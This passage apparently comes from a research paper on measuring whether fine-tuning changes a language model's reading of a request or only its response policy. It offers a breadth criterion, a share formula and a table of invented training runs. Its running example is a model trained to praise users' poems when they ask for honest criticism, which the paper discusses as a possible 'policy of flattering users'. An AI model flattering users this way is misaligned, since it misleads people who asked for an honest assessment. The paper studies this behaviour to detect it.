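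Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the knowledge chatbots show in their answers does not guide their conversational behaviour, and that more training of the same kind will never connect the two. A chatbot could then explain what a poet wanted without that knowledge affecting its reply to the poet. If that were true in general, models would have no readings in the sense used here, because a reading has to guide several kinds of output. But the edited network's travel advice did follow from the tower's new location, and the harm direction also affected more than one kind of output. Knowledge therefore seems to guide behaviour in some cases but not others.

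Written reasoning adds a complication. Qwen3-8B's preferred meaning of "some" changed twice as it reasoned, so it had not settled on a reading when the prompt ended. With z for the reasoning, the formula for the chance of a reply becomes

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_r P(r | x, z) · π(y | r, x, z)

The model writes its reasoning before it settles on a reading of the request, so something very like a policy for what to write comes before the reading. Suppose training taught the model only to begin its reasoning with a guess about the user's feelings. It might then conclude that a user who shares a poem wants comfort, and praise the poem. Training would have changed how the model reads the request by changing what it writes.

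We can handle this by saying which output we mean, and at what point. In the example, training changed how the model reads the request after reasoning, but not before. Likewise, if a model's paraphrase of a request disagrees with its reply, researchers can measure how much training changed each. This means no longer assuming that every request has a single reading, but we can still compare the base and tuned models one output at a time.

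### A criterion of breadth

If a model's reading of an instruction can be partial, whether training changed that reading should be a matter of degree. The most usable criterion is how broadly the outputs change. A change counts as a change in reading to the extent that it affects every output that depends on what was asked. A change in response policy affects only some of those outputs, such as replies to poets.

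Researchers can use the base model to decide which outputs depend on what was asked. They give it some requests that plainly ask for criticism and others that plainly ask for encouragement, and look for outputs that differ between the two. A paraphrase of the request will differ, and so will a verdict on whether somebody else's reply was suitable. A count of the poem's lines will not. For each output j that does depend on the request, they then calculate

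share_j = (tuned_j − base_j) / (expected_j − base_j)

where expected_j is the value we would see if only the reading had changed. A share of 1 means that the output moved as far as a changed reading predicts, and 0 means that it didn't move.

As in the earlier tests, researchers should check that the tuned model still recognises plain requests for criticism, and should include kinds of output that training is unlikely to have covered. Chen and colleagues show why unfamiliar outputs matter with an example of two programs that give the distance an object falls in a given time. One looks up the distance in a table of measurements, and the other calculates it from d = ½gt². On a test drawn partly from the stored cases, the table scores 83% and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only the formula can handle a time that isn't in the table. A tuned model could similarly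 have learned a separate habit for each familiar kind of question, and an unfamiliar kind would expose this.

A broad change in a model's responses may be a change in its understanding of instructions or only evidence of one, depending on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, from model-based accounts, on which it consists in something inside the system. On an ability-based account, a broad enough set of coordinated changes in responses is a change in understanding. On a model-based account, the breadth suggests that the responses share an internal state, and researchers would want to find one intervention that changes them all. The accounts have different implications for a model with so many separate habits that no test found a situation they didn't cover, but such models are probably rare.

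Here is how the criterion applies to three invented training runs, all of which raise praise for the poem to 76%. The values expected from a changed reading are 0.76 for the first row and 0.77 for the others:

| Output | Base model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user's poem | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Says the user wanted encouragement | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
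| Paraphrases the user's request as one for encouragement | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Says a friend's gushing reply gave another poet what she asked for | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ends a story about another poet's request with "say something kind" | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Both hypotheses predict the rise in praise, so only the last four rows help distinguish them. In run A, their average share is 0.97. The model now treats "honest opinion" as a request for encouragement wherever the phrase appears, so its reading has clearly changed. In run B, the average is 0.01. The model praises its own users' poems but otherwise treats the phrase as it did before, so its policy has changed.

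The average in run C is 0.50, but no single output moved halfway. Every output moved if the user was asking the model, but none did if somebody was asking a friend. The model may now read "honest opinion" as a plea for encouragement, but only in requests addressed to itself. Or it may read the phrase as before and have learned to praise its users' poems and describe its users as wanting praise. Both descriptions predict every number in the column. Finding one internal change that moved the first three outputs together would be slight evidence for the first description, but a general policy of flattering users could also have a single source. A developer could still use the column to predict where the praise will appear, without knowing which description is right, if either is.
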